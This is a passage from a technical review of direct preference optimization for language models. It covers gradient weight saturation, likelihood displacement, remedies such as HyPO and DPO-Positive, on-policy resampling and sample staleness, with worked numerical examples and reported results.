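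Wu and colleagues used the finding to build SAGE, a method that rescores pools of stored pairs with the current model and trains only on the highest-scoring ones. They call this "on-policy selection", although the model generates no new responses. SAGE scores the two responses separately and divides by length, so here the curvature can change the order, and leaving curvature out lowered results by 2.9 points on each of two harder benchmarks. The pairs that SAGE discards for high curvature coincided with gradient spikes in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for the pairs it keeps. Selection like this avoids training on pairs the policy has already learned, but few useful pairs remain once the policy has learned most of the dataset.

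### When the weight shrinks too early

The DPO margin is β(a − a_ref), where a is the log-probability of the positive minus that of the negative under the policy, and a_ref is the same difference under the reference policy. If a_ref is strongly negative, the weight can decay while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, which is called premature satisfaction. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* gives an example in which β is 1, a_ref is −3 and a is −1, so the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.119.

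The paper's remedy, HyPO, changes one line of the loss. It replaces the margin with

$$m_{\text{HyPO}} = \beta\,\big(a - \max(0,\, a_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

HyPO treats the reference policy as neutral when it favours the negative, and changes nothing when it favours the positive. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73, and the weight stays above one half until the policy gives the positive a higher probability than the negative.

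Pairs like this are common. On UltraFeedback, the reference policy favoured the negative in about 45% of pairs, even after preference training with SimPO, a method that omits the reference policy and compares average log-probabilities per token. Length may explain part of this figure, because the paper compares the log-probabilities of whole responses. Every additional token lowers the total, so a long positive can have a lower log-probability than a short negative.

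In one comparison, HyPO and DPO started from the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint and used the same settings. The policy gave the positive the higher probability in 55.9% of evaluation pairs after DPO and in 60.4% after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges answers, HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a stronger reference policy and a constant that every pair has to exceed. On two Llama-3 models, that version beat DPO by 8.9 points on average. Without those additions the gain was 4.7 points, so the one-line change accounts for a little over half of the 8.9-point gain.

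Whether the DPO weight decays too early depends on the goal of training. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty for leaving the reference policy satisfies a = a_ref + (r⁺ − r⁻)/β, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the true rewards of the two responses. With β = 1, a_ref = −3 and a reward difference of 2, the best value of a is −1, the point in the example. This optimal policy still ranks the pair wrongly, because the difference in reward is too small to outweigh the reference policy's strong bias toward the worse response. Someone who wants the regularised optimum would call this correct, but someone who wants the policy to generate the better answer more often than the worse one would disagree and accept a larger departure from the reference policy.

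HyPO also removes DPO's safeguard against wrong labels. If the reference policy correctly favours a response mislabelled as the negative, DPO reduces the pair's weight sooner, whereas HyPO keeps it high. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* lists this amplification of label noise among its limitations.

The reference policy can also keep the weight high for longer than necessary. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) point out in *AMaPO* that a pair the policy already ranks correctly still has a weight of at least one half if the reference policy favours the positive even more strongly. HyPO leaves these pairs as they are. AMaPO drops the reference policy and compares each pair with the rest of its batch. Pairs whose length-normalised score is below the batch average get an extra threshold that rises with their distance from the average, which raises their weight; other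 pairs get none. Mislabelled pairs are likely to be among those furthest below the average.

### Improbable positives still have a gradient

A common explanation for vanishing gradients is that the reference policy gives the positive examples very little probability. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) train models that process images and text on progressively harder pairs. They warn that difficult off-policy pairs may cause vanishing gradients if the reference policy stays fixed.

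Ordinary DPO training starts with a weight of one half on every pair, as Cai and colleagues note, so the weight cannot cause a loss of gradient at that point. This holds even for a pair whose positive example has a log-probability of −400.

The direction term does not vanish for such a pair either. If training could adjust each next token's score directly, the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score would be 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The slope is 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001 and 0.001 for a token with probability 0.999, so improbable text tends to have the larger gradient. The claim does hold for reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples, because a response that the policy never generates contributes nothing to the gradient.

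In a curriculum, the policy has already changed by the time training reaches the hard pairs, so their margins may not be zero. But a hard pair's weight is small only if earlier training raised its margin. If earlier training lowered the margin to −2, for example, the weight is 0.88. Li, Yan and colleagues reset the reference policy between stages, which returns the weight to one half in both cases. This strengthens the gradient for pairs whose margins had risen and weakens it for pairs whose margins had fallen.

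Saturation can still prevent the policy from ever learning to write an improbable positive, even when there is a gradient at the start. Suppose the positive has a log-probability of −400, the negative has one of −50, and β = 0.1. If training raises the positive by 20 and leaves the negative unchanged, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12. If it raises the positive by 50, the margin is 5 and learning has practically stopped. The positive's log-probability is then −350, and the policy will still never generate it.

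The model's own responses are less prone to this. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the original UltraFeedback responses with responses the model regenerated for the same dataset. The regenerated responses had log-probability differences under the reference policy (a_ref) that were closer to zero on average and less spread out. When a_ref is near zero, a positive margin usually also means that the policy ranks the pair correctly.

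### How a step can lower the positive

Likelihood displacement, the fall of the positive's probability while the loss decreases, comes from the direction term. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by C(g⁺ − g⁻), where C is the step size times β times the weight. To find how much a log-probability changes, take the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

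$$\text{change in } \log\pi(y^+\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\text{change in } \log\pi(y^-\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The positive example loses probability if the inner product of the two gradients, g⁺ and g⁻, exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Even then, the gap between the two log-probabilities does not shrink, because it changes by C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives this condition and calls the effect "gradient entanglement" because the change in each log-probability depends on the gradient of the other.

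The table shows three cases with only two parameters. The changes are in units of C.

| Gradient of positive | Gradient of negative | Inner product | Change in positive | Change in negative | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |

When the gradient is (1, 0) for the positive response and (2, 1) for the negative, the step goes in the direction (−1, −1). Both log-probabilities fall, but the negative's falls three times as far. Swapping the two gradients makes both responses more likely, which is a problem if the negative is a dangerous answer. The gap grows by the same amount in all three cases, so neither the loss nor the margin shows which one occurred.

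However similar the two gradients are, the positive's probability can fall only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺. For it to fall, the inner product must exceed ‖g⁺‖², and the inner product can be at most the product of the two lengths. Yuan and colleagues observed that g⁻ was often longer. Training may contribute to this, since it makes the negative less probable and improbable text tends to have larger gradients.

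The weight appears only in C, which multiplies both changes, so a small weight slows displacement but cannot reverse it. Methods that raise the weight, such as HyPO, speed up displacement in any pair that meets the condition. When a model trains on many pairs, they all move the same parameters, and Razin and colleagues prove that additional examples can make a positive's probability fall further. This is to be expected when the same response is the negative in another pair, but they show that it can also happen with unrelated preferences.

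### Which pairs cause the fall

In 2024, several groups tried to explain why positives become less likely under DPO, and their first candidate explanation was the wording that the two responses share. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in a single token partway through. The contributions of the tokens before the difference cancel, and the differing token of the positive gains probability, as intended. The tokens after the difference lose probability, because DPO raises them in the context of the positive but lowers them in the very similar context of the negative. The proof assumes that the model is more confident in these tokens after the positive's differing token than after the negative's, so the downward push is stronger. The positive loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

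They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer gained probability. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the correct answer lost probability, and it lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The similarity between the two gradients was negative for the one-word answers and rose with the length of the shared ending.

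The probability of the preferred answer can fall even when answers are one word long, however. Razin and colleagues found this displacement in every model they tried. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 on average, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. The one-word theorem of Yuan and colleagues gives a different result because it assumes that only the last layer is trained, which keeps the model's internal representation of the prompt fixed. Razin and colleagues let that representation change as well.

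A model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its representation of the text so far with the token's own vector. In an invented example, the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation along the difference of their vectors, (−1, −1), which changes the three scores by −1, −3 and +1 units. Because the probabilities must sum to one, each log-probability changes by the token's score change minus the probability-weighted average change, which is −0.9. The log-probability of "No" therefore changes by −0.1, that of "Never" by −2.1 and that of "Yes" by +1.9. Subtracting the vectors removes what the two negative answers have in common, and the remaining direction happens to favour the opposite answer, "Yes".

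For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response to get two vectors, h⁺ and h⁻. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^-\rangle - \|h^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for displacement, with representations in place of gradients, and can be computed without a training step. The researchers trained separate models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five score levels. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more probability its positives lost. In the low-scoring groups, the positives gained probability.

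Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement on the same data. So although shared wording can cause displacement, it explains little of it in a varied dataset. Length seems to matter more, since in pairs with a high CHES score the negative response was often longer than the positive one. This fits the gradient condition, because a longer response usually has a larger gradient.

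The most serious result of Razin and colleagues is that DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when it is trained to prefer refusals. They had a model generate two answers to each unsafe prompt from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and used a judge model to mark refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model chose which one was the positive example. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and compliant answers became more likely.

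Both responses in these pairs came from the model before training, so they were on-policy at the first step, but the displacement still occurred. In the same experiments, DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models raised the probability of the positives and did not reduce refusals. The degree of difference between the two responses mattered more here than whether the policy had written them.

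### From falling probabilities to broken text

When positives and negatives both lose probability, other responses have to gain it. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts of a typical training run: the negative's probability drops drastically, training then does little except suppress negatives, and the lost probability spreads over responses outside the dataset.

Their explanation is based on the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities. The derivative for the negative is π⁺/π⁻ times as large as the one for the positive, with the opposite sign. As π⁻ approaches zero, the derivative for the negative grows without limit while the one for the positive vanishes. This is correct but somewhat misleading, because training adjusts the parameters, and probabilities change only as a result. A very small probability changes only slightly when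 the parameters change, which cancels the growth in its derivative. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size, at β times the weight, so they vanish together. The remaining asymmetry is that the log-probabilities of improbable responses tend to have larger gradients with respect to the parameters.

Yan and colleagues tracked training in a toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the data. Each positive and negative started with a probability of 0.12. The positives gained probability at first but began to lose it again within 500 epochs, while the two unseen responses gained. They then simulated off-policy data by starting responses at 0.02 instead. They argue that on-policy pairs suffer less because the negative starts at a higher probability and takes longer to reach zero. But the positives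 also fell in the first run, where both responses started at on-policy probabilities. Starting on-policy delays the decline, which may be enough if training stops in time.

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ren and Sutherland (2025) showed that lowering rejected tokens squeezes probability towards tokens the model already favoured. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step lowers the last one. If training can adjust the scores directly, they change in proportion to +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The first token's score rises so much more than the second's that the second loses probability, even though it was not a target. If the second token began a better answer, that answer is now less likely.

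*ECHO* documents probability moving to initially unlikely tokens, the opposite of squeezing. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving, using a loss that compares average log-probabilities per token. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, it mostly repeated "textt", a rare token that had absorbed 89% of the probability lost by other tokens. The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models. The tokens that took over had typically started 17 to 39 units of log-probability below the model's preferred ones, so squeezing cannot explain their rise.

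The model collapsed because its internal representations shifted by nearly the same vector at every position, in both positive and negative responses. In four collapsing runs, this shift alone lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 units per token, but changed the difference between them by less than 3. Such a shift therefore has little effect on a loss that depends only on the difference. Adding the vector to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect during generation reduced the share of broken samples from 100% to zero.

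DPO did not collapse in these experiments, probably because of saturation. Li and colleagues calculated the per-token gap between positive and negative at which the weight falls to about 1% of its initial value. The table compares this gap with the results of training on UltraFeedback, for the usual amount of training and three times as much. The win rates are the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

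| Loss | Starting model | Gap per token | Broken samples: usual, triple | Win rate: usual, triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference policy | Llama-2-7B | 42 | 99%, 99% | 26%, 17% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 0.7%, 80% | 10%, 7% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 1.3%, 0% | 63%, 34% |
| DPO | Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 3%, 1% | 68%, 66% |

DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so a gap of 0.3 per token is enough to make the weight negligible. This loss of gradient keeps the shared shift small. The per-token ranking loss keeps a substantial weight until the gap is over a hundred times larger, and its reference policy made no difference to the outcome. Making pairs contribute for longer can therefore do harm, at least when the pairs are fixed.

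Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to have lower win rates for their generated text (rank correlation −0.78). The exact figure may not generalise, because most runs started from models without instruction training and most settings had only one random seed. The result is still a reason for caution about methods supported mainly by ranking accuracy, including AMaPO and, in part, HyPO.

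### Changing the loss and keeping the data

Several methods try to stop displacement by giving the positive a larger coefficient than the negative. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the positive is less probable than under the reference policy:

$$m_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = m - \lambda \max\!\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big)$$

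While the penalty is active, the direction term becomes kg⁺ − g⁻, with k = 1 + λ/β. The positive then gains probability if the inner product of the gradients is less than k‖g⁺‖², which is a looser condition than without the penalty. The negative loses probability only if the inner product is less than ‖g⁻‖²/k, which is a stricter one. In the example with g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the positive rises only if k is above 2, and the negative falls only if k is below 2.5. At k = 3 both rise equally, so the gap between them stops growing. At k = 4 the negative rises more than the positive.

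A suitable value of k therefore depends on the pair, while λ is one number for the whole dataset. Yuan and colleagues propose setting k to the length of g⁻ divided by the length of g⁺, which always moves both responses in the intended directions unless the gradients are exactly parallel. In the example this gives k ≈ 2.24, but the gap then grows by 0.76 units per step instead of 2, and training has to measure both gradient lengths. SimPO does something similar with less computation by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. This makes k equal to the number of tokens in the negative divided by the number in the positive, which helps most with long negatives.

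A second common remedy adds an SFT term for the positive. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, this term is always active, and it doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so it also supplies a gradient to saturated pairs. Late in training, however, it dominates the gradient. Suppose β is 0.1 and the SFT term has a coefficient of 0.05. At the start, the positive's gradient coefficient is twice the negative's. By the time the margin reaches 5, it is more than 70 times as large, and training has in effect become plain SFT on the stored positives. This is desirable if they are excellent answers, but the policy learns to imitate them even if they are no better than what it can already write.

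These remedies do raise the probability of the positives. On the Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that it tended to fall under DPO but rose consistently under four losses with an explicit term for the positives, including DPO-Positive. But raising it did not guarantee sound text. In the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, at three times the usual amount of training, a single rare token still received between 71% and 81% of the displaced probability, whether the remedy was an SFT term, DPO-Positive or a third penalty of this kind. Only 2% of samples were broken with the SFT term, compared with 24% with DPO-Positive. Penalising the shared shift itself prevented the collapse on four base models with little loss of ranking accuracy.

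*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) acts instead on a response outside the pair. Its method, also abbreviated DPOP, stores with each pair the answer that the reference policy produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. The loss penalises this answer only while the policy gives the negative a higher probability than the positive. This blocks one obvious destination for displaced probability, but requires generating one more answer per prompt. It also assumes that the stored answer should become less likely, which no judge checks and which will often be false for a capable reference policy.

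For the model that had lost its refusals, Razin and colleagues compared adding an SFT term with discarding the pairs most likely to cause displacement. The SFT term prevented the fall in the refusal rate. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the rate considerably more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

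## Drawing positives from the current policy

Unlike remedies that change the loss, resampling keeps the DPO loss and changes the dataset. It replaces pairs the policy has already learned with new pairs whose positives are answers the policy can already produce.

### The loop

Most versions repeat the same steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample K responses to each from a copy of the policy, called the generator.
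2. Score or check the responses, and discard the unusable ones.
3. Choose a positive for each prompt, usually the response with the highest score.
4. Choose a negative, usually the response with the lowest score. Some methods keep a stored negative instead, as D2O does with answers that people have labelled as bad.
5. Update the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
6. After s updates, copy the policy's parameters to the generator and, in some versions, to the reference policy too. Then return to step 1.

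Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use a simple version that samples two new responses per prompt at every update and keeps the reference policy fixed. The policy's parameters affect which responses are sampled, but the update treats the responses as fixed text. Each pair therefore contributes the ordinary DPO gradient, with the same weight and direction term as a pair from a stored dataset.

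Sampling from the current policy at every update removes the two mismatches that Guo and colleagues distinguish in offline training. The first is between the dataset and the policy's output at the start of training, which fine-tuning on the dataset can reduce but not eliminate. The second develops as the policy moves away from its starting point during training.

A larger K gives the judge more responses to choose from. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang et al., 2024) found that taking the best and worst of four responses roughly doubled the quality gap compared with sampling two. This is close to the increase expected from random sampling. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap grows by a factor of 1.8 from two samples to four, but by only 1.4 from four to eight. With four responses, the policy needed half as many training steps to reach the same win rate, but ended further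 from its starting point.

Another option is to train on every pair of responses whose rewards differ. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) does this in a small test problem with known rewards, and discards all the pairs when the policy generates a new set of responses.

New samples do not by themselves restore the weight to one half. If the reference policy stays fixed and the policy has learned to prefer polite answers, a new pair that differs in politeness already has a positive margin. Resetting the reference policy, as SPIN does, returns every margin to zero, but it also loosens the tie to the original model. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a loop that resets it in every round. If each round reached its exact optimum for a reward r, it would multiply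 the policy by exp(r/β) and renormalise, so that after T rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, T exact rounds at β have the same optimum as a single round at β/T. Ten exact rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore take the policy as far from the original as one round at β = 0.01. If the reference policy stays fixed, every round has the same optimum, however often the policy generates new data.

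### What makes a sample a positive

A sample from the policy comes without a label, and the policy would learn nothing from random labels, so the information about quality has to come from another source.

Reward models usually supply the labels for open-ended tasks. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored responses to ordinary user requests with an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and paired the best with the worst. This ranking is relative, so the best of eight bad answers still becomes a positive unless a minimum score excludes it. Guo and colleagues add that a reward model is trained on older responses, which the current policy's output may no longer resemble. The reward model's labels can therefore become less reliable as training proceeds.

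Guo and colleagues instead prompted a large language model to choose between two responses. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, to avoid a bias towards whichever response came first. They could change which responses the judge preferred by changing its instructions. When they asked it to prefer short answers, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40, while its quality remained above that of the starting model. In *SVSR* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, the judge also checks the logic of a response and how well it verifies its own work, as well as the final answer. The method drops ambiguous or low-quality pairs.

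In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. Lanchantin and colleagues used a verifier that treats 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and picked a random correct response as the positive and a random incorrect one as the negative. A response with faulty reasoning can pass this check if its final answer is correct. But the check can show that all the responses are wrong, which a ranking cannot do.

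Roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch yielded no pair, because the responses were all correct or all incorrect. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 66% of cases, and the policy will have generated eight solutions without producing a pair. The hardest problems most often lack a positive, even though a positive would be most useful there.

Some methods label responses with the policy's own implicit reward instead of using an outside judge. *SAIL* (2026) describes this approach as attractive for image generators because good preference data are scarce. If the loss uses the same reference policy as the labels, each new pair has a positive margin by construction. The pair's gradient weight therefore starts below one half, and training reinforces the policy's existing ranking, including its mistakes.

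An instruction can also serve as a label. The policy receives the prompt with an added request, such as "answer carefully and without insults", and its response becomes the positive for the original prompt. This takes little effort, but it assumes that the policy followed the request and that doing so improved the answer. The response is also on-policy only for the longer prompt, and the policy might hardly ever produce it without the added request.

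When people or expensive models do the labelling, the cost of labels may limit K more than the cost of generation does. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) assumes that the cost of ranking grows in proportion to the number of responses. On that assumption, a budget of 2,000 labelled responses covers 1,000 prompts with two responses each, or 250 prompts with eight. Its method generates up to 128 responses per prompt and selects a small, varied subset for labelling.

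### How often to sample again

The *staleness* of a response is the number of updates between the version of the policy that generated it and the version being trained on it. If the generator receives new parameters at every update, and training waits for its output, staleness is zero. If it receives them every s updates, staleness rises from zero to s − 1 and then resets. When training is done in rounds, the policy may train on a whole dataset, perhaps several times, before generating another. By the end of a round, the pairs can have the same problems as any fixed dataset.

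Sampling less often reduces the number of responses generated only if training uses each response more than once. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained for 256 steps with 512 samples per step, about 130,000 in total, whether the policy generated enough for one step at a time or for 64. Larger batches help mainly by letting many machines generate in parallel without stopping for each update.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes generation as the most resource-intensive part of reinforcement learning for language models. Its speed depends partly on the software. With a seven-billion-parameter model, Noukhovitch and colleagues found a specialised generation library twelve times faster than a common training library. Sampling at every step also means calling the judge at every step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) avoids these repeated calls by generating one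 batch of on-policy pairs before training begins, which practitioners can then mix with existing data.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared different intervals, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table's mathematics columns give accuracy in per cent after training on mathematics. The other two columns give the scores GPT-4 assigned for following instructions after separate training on user requests.

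| New samples | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Only before training | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

On mathematics, drawing new samples every hundred steps worked as well as drawing them every step, within the margin of error. On user requests, sampling at every step had a slight lead, whose size depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4, the scores for the three sampling intervals were within about a point of one another on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard, sampling every ten steps scored 43.0 against 50.4 for sampling at every step. The margins of error for the mathematics scores come from repeated answers by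 one trained model, not from repeated training runs, so small differences in either direction mean little.

A hundred steps will not be harmless in every run, because the learning rate determines how far the policy moves in each step. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that results worsened with more updates per batch, though two updates worked about as well as one. Online DPO held up best and was the only method they compared that still learned reasonably well with 64 updates per batch. Larger policies lost less performance than smaller ones. Fine-tuning on only the better of two samples deteriorated with stale data, so they suggest that DPO's tolerance may come from comparing two responses.

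DPO's loss is well defined for responses from any source, which gives it an advantage over GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that needs samples from the current policy. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group and uses the difference to estimate the gradient of the policy's expected reward. Samples from older versions of the policy distort that estimate. In experiments in *GAC* (2026), GRPO deteriorated as samples became staler and collapsed at a lag of 32 updates. The paper's method, which controls how the gradients from successive updates line up, remained stable at that lag.

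Generation and training can also run at the same time on separate machines. In the set-up of Noukhovitch and colleagues, the generator writes the next batch while the policy trains on the previous one, so samples are always one update old. For a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the running time by 38% and left the win rate unchanged at 57.2%. On school mathematics problems with a smaller model, it cut the time from 218 to 129 minutes, and accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 52.2% without the overlap. In less tightly coupled systems, staleness builds up both while the generator is writing a response and while the finished response waits to be used for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures the two separately. Long responses accumulate more staleness during generation.

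Better-chosen samples can also reduce the cost. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) draws some pairs from two modified versions of the policy, one that exaggerates the changes made by training and one that partly undoes them. This reduced labelling and computing costs by more than 40% when the policy generated new pairs after each pass through the data.

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes fixed pairs safer to reuse, but it generates no new responses and so adds no positives that the dataset lacks. Its loss multiplies each implicit reward by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at the last snapshot of the policy, and clips that ratio to a narrow range. In tests on small models, the policy strayed less from the reference policy over repeated passes. However, capping the ratio for a whole response is strict, because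 small changes across tokens add up. If every token in a 200-token answer gains 0.001 in log-probability, the ratio is already 1.22.

### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, and the policy assigns them these probabilities: A 0.2, B 0.7, C 0.001 and D 0.099. B is a bad answer and serves as the negative. The positive is either C, an expert's answer from a fixed dataset, or A, a good answer sampled from the policy.

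Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO in a model of this kind, where each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, θ. An answer's probability is exp(θ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over all the answers. In the direction term, the parts of the two gradients that come from this shared sum cancel. One DPO step therefore raises the positive's logit by a small amount ε, lowers the negative's by the same ε, and leaves the other two logits alone. To first order, the probability of answer i changes by

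$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta\theta_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta\theta_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. With C as the positive, it is 0.001ε − 0.7ε = −0.699ε. B's probability then changes by 0.7 × (−1 + 0.699)ε = −0.2107ε and C's by 0.001 × (1 + 0.699)ε = +0.0017ε. C therefore gains about 0.8% of the probability that B loses (0.0017/0.2107).

When A is the positive, the average change is 0.2ε − 0.7ε = −0.5ε. B loses 0.7 × 0.5ε = 0.35ε and A gains 0.2 × 1.5ε = 0.3ε, about 86% of B's loss. The table lists all the changes in units of ε.

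| Answer | Probability | Change, C positive | Share of B's loss | Change, A positive | Share of B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.1398 | 66.4% | +0.3000 | 85.7% |
| B | 0.7 | −0.2107 | – | −0.3500 | – |
| C | 0.001 | +0.0017 | 0.8% | +0.0005 | 0.1% |
| D | 0.099 | +0.0692 | 32.8% | +0.0495 | 14.1% |

The rest of what B loses goes to the answers outside the pair, in proportion to the probabilities they already have. When C is the positive, A and D receive 99% of B's loss. Most of that goes to A, a good answer, but a third goes to D, which no judge has looked at. When A is the positive, D's share falls to a seventh, and B loses more.

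C does have a gradient. When C is the positive, its log-probability rises by 1.7ε, slightly more than the 1.5ε that A gains when A is the positive, but C's probability is so small that it barely increases in absolute terms. The margin grows by 2βε in both cases, so the loss falls equally fast and doesn't reflect that A's probability rises far more than C's.

The figures describe a single step, and the outcome can differ over many steps. Once C's logit has risen by 5.3 and B's has fallen by 5.3, C is as likely as A. With β = 0.1, the margin at that point is only about 1.1 and the weight is still 0.26, so training on the fixed pair can make C as likely as A. With β = 1, the margin would be 10.6 and the weight about 0.00002, so learning would have stopped long before that point. In this example, a rare positive therefore slows learning at first, but prevents C from catching up with A only if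 the weight gets too close to zero beforehand.

The logits in the example are also independent, whereas all of a language model's responses depend on the same parameters. A training step meant to make the positive more likely also changes the probabilities of similar answers, and can make the positive less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The shares of 0.8% and 86% therefore illustrate how normalisation works and are not estimates for a real model.

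A more basic limit of on-policy sampling is that the policy has to find the best answer first. If that answer is C, eight samples would include it less than 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that a response that never appears in the data receives no preference signal. In their theorem its probability stays the same, but in the four-answer model only its logit stays fixed, and its probability changes as the other logits change. When A is the positive, C's probability rises slightly as a side effect, and no faster than D's in relative terms. Resampling also needs a judge that can tell the samples apart, which gets harder as they become more alike.

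### Making expert answers likely first

If the policy never produces the best answer, another approach is to keep the expert's answer and change the policy until that answer becomes likely. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) does this for models that describe images. Such models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. Sampling two descriptions and choosing the better one helps little if both contain the same invented object.

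Their method, OPA-DPO, has four steps:

1. The model describes a set of images.
2. GPT-4V, a stronger model, marks the false sentences and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. The model goes through supervised fine-tuning on the corrected descriptions and on the good descriptions already in the dataset.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference policy. Both kinds of good description serve as positives, and the model's original descriptions as negatives.

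Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if the reference policy gives it more than some small probability, regardless of who wrote it. A stricter definition requires the current policy to have generated the response, and by that definition the corrected descriptions remain off-policy throughout. The model generates only once, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the positives before DPO begins.

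They justify the fine-tuning step by the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, any policy that produces it incurs an infinite penalty. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but the practical conclusion still holds. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises a log-probability from −400 to −5 only if the response's reward exceeds that of typical responses by about 40 points. They also argue that the DPO weight drops to nearly zero after a single update on such a response. That is unlikely at normal learning rates, though the weight can certainly become negligible before the response becomes likely.

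Supervised fine-tuning also raises the probability of an unlikely answer only slightly at first. In the four-answer example, a first fine-tuning step on C would give C only 1.4% of the probability that B loses. But the fine-tuning gradient does not shrink as C's probability rises relative to the reference policy, so training can keep raising it until C is common.

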